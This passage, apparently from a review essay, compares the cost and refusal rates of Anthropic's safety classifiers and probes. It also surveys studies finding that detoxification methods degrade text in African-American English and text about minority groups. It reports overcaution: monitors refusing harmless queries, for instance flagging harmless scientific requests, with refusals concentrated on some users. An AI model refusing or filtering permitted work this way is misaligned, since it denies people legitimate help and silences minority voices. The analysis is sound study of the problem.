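Anthropic's papers on its own safeguards give figures for real users' conversations, though these systems block text instead of steering it. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which uses one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers calculated this from the cost per token and assumed an efficient implementation, so it is not a measured delay.

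On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is a net increase of only about 19 refused conversations, so the true increase could easily be 50% smaller or larger.

Cunningham and colleagues report on later versions. They express the cost of each system as a percentage of the cost of an input-and-output pair like the one from 2025:

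| System | Relative cost | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last two systems use little compute because they seldom run the large classifier. If the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one and passes on 10% of the traffic, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 of the compute needed to always run the large one. A probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of the traffic, which lowers the total to about 0.055, or about an eighth of the total with the small classifier. The remaining savings came from newer models and better engineering.

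The 3.5% is a percentage of the earlier safeguards' overhead, not the overhead added to the guarded model. If those safeguards added about 23.7%, as the 2025 system did, the new system would add roughly 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the classifiers and the guarded models changed between the two papers.

Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% didn't come from the new architecture, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The 2025 figure is a share of conversations and the 2026 figures are shares of queries, so they aren't directly comparable.

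The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the answers. It includes any queries that deserved a refusal, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05%. This shows that a monitor can check every answer and still interrupt very few harmless ones, at least when it looks for a narrow and unusual kind of harm. Monitoring for rudeness would be harder, because harmless conversations contain borderline rudeness far more often than text resembling instructions for nerve gas.

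Some users can also face a high refusal rate even when the average is low. At the same overall refusal rate, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If all refused queries came from one per cent of the traffic, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% within that traffic.

### Lost dialects and topics

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues had already found such a concentration of errors when they tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2 Medium: further training on nontoxic text, the per-step methods PPLM and GeDi, and a filter that generates ten complete outputs and keeps the least toxic.

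"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" measured how well detoxified models predicted three sets of harmless tweets: tweets in African-American English, versions of the same tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. With GeDi, the gap between the dialects widened as the steering became stronger. The unsteered model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and the strongest setting raised that ratio to nearly 400.

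Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with the original GPT-2's. The detoxified continuations did worse on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African-American English. When judging which text stayed on topic, the crowdworkers chose GeDi's only half as often for these prompts as for the White-Aligned ones.

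Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity. Any method that relies on the classifier then avoids both.

Welbl and colleagues found the same kind of damage in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Filtering the training data, filtering the output and steering with PPLM all lowered the automatic toxicity scores, but detoxification made the model worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Human raters also often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that some text still received after strong detoxification, so a further drop in the score could mean that the method was removing harmless text.

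Their experiment directly compares output filtering with per-step steering. The filter generated up to four complete continuations and stopped at the first with a very low toxicity score. If none scored that low, it kept the least toxic of the four.

| Method | Toxicity probability, nontoxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44% | 87% |
| PPLM at every step | 25% | 76% |
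| Output filter | 5% | 31% |

The filter was far more effective than PPLM. It was presumably also faster, since PPLM took so much compute that Welbl and colleagues tested it on only a tenth of the prompts. But PPLM is old and slow compared with today's methods, so this result doesn't extend to a projection that takes little compute.

The models and methods in these studies are now outdated, but some of the training data is still in use. SASA derives its boundary from the same collection of Jigsaw comments that Xu and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues left out comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, while Ko and colleagues labeled them all toxic. This could make the bias worse if unfamiliar dialect is one of the things annotators disagree about.

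Ko and colleagues later tested how steering affects different groups, using 776 prompts about actresses and 776 about actors. Without steering, Llama-2-7B wrote something toxic for 6.6% of the prompts about women and 3.1% of those about men. With either SASA or RAD, the two rates were about equal. This is encouraging, but the test measured only toxicity. Detecting the damage that Xu and colleagues found would require checking whether the steered model can still write well about each group and in each dialect.

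### Does rewriting have the same fault?

The bias remains when the intervention comes after the text is finished. The filter that Xu and colleagues tested acts only on finished outputs, but it also produced worse text for prompts in African-American English because it chose among the outputs with the same classifier as PPLM. However, the filter selects one of several drafts, while an editor can keep most of a draft and change a few words, so this result doesn't show whether rewriting does as much harm.

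Steering would probably reduce dialect across all texts, whereas editing the output once would affect only the texts that are flagged. Suppose a text has ten places where the dialect form and the standard form are equally likely. If steering lowers the dialect form's probability from 50% to 45% each time, a text that uses dialect in all ten places becomes only 35% as likely as before, though nobody would notice the change at any one word. Now suppose a detector wrongly flags 3% of harmless dialect texts and an editor rewrites them in standard English. Those texts lose the dialect completely, and the other 97% are unchanged.

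A good editor could do better by removing an insult while keeping both the dialect and the subject. An automatic editor may instead remove the subject and keep the insult, as MaRCo did when it deleted "black" from a racist complaint. The editor's training data matters as much as the detector's. If annotators mistook dialect for abuse when they wrote the example rewrites, the editor will learn to remove dialect.

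Damage from editing is easier to find than damage from steering, because both the original and the edited text are available. A developer can count how often text in each dialect gets flagged and read what the editor changed. Steering leaves no unsteered version, so the developer has to generate one separately, and random sampling alone will make the two texts differ.
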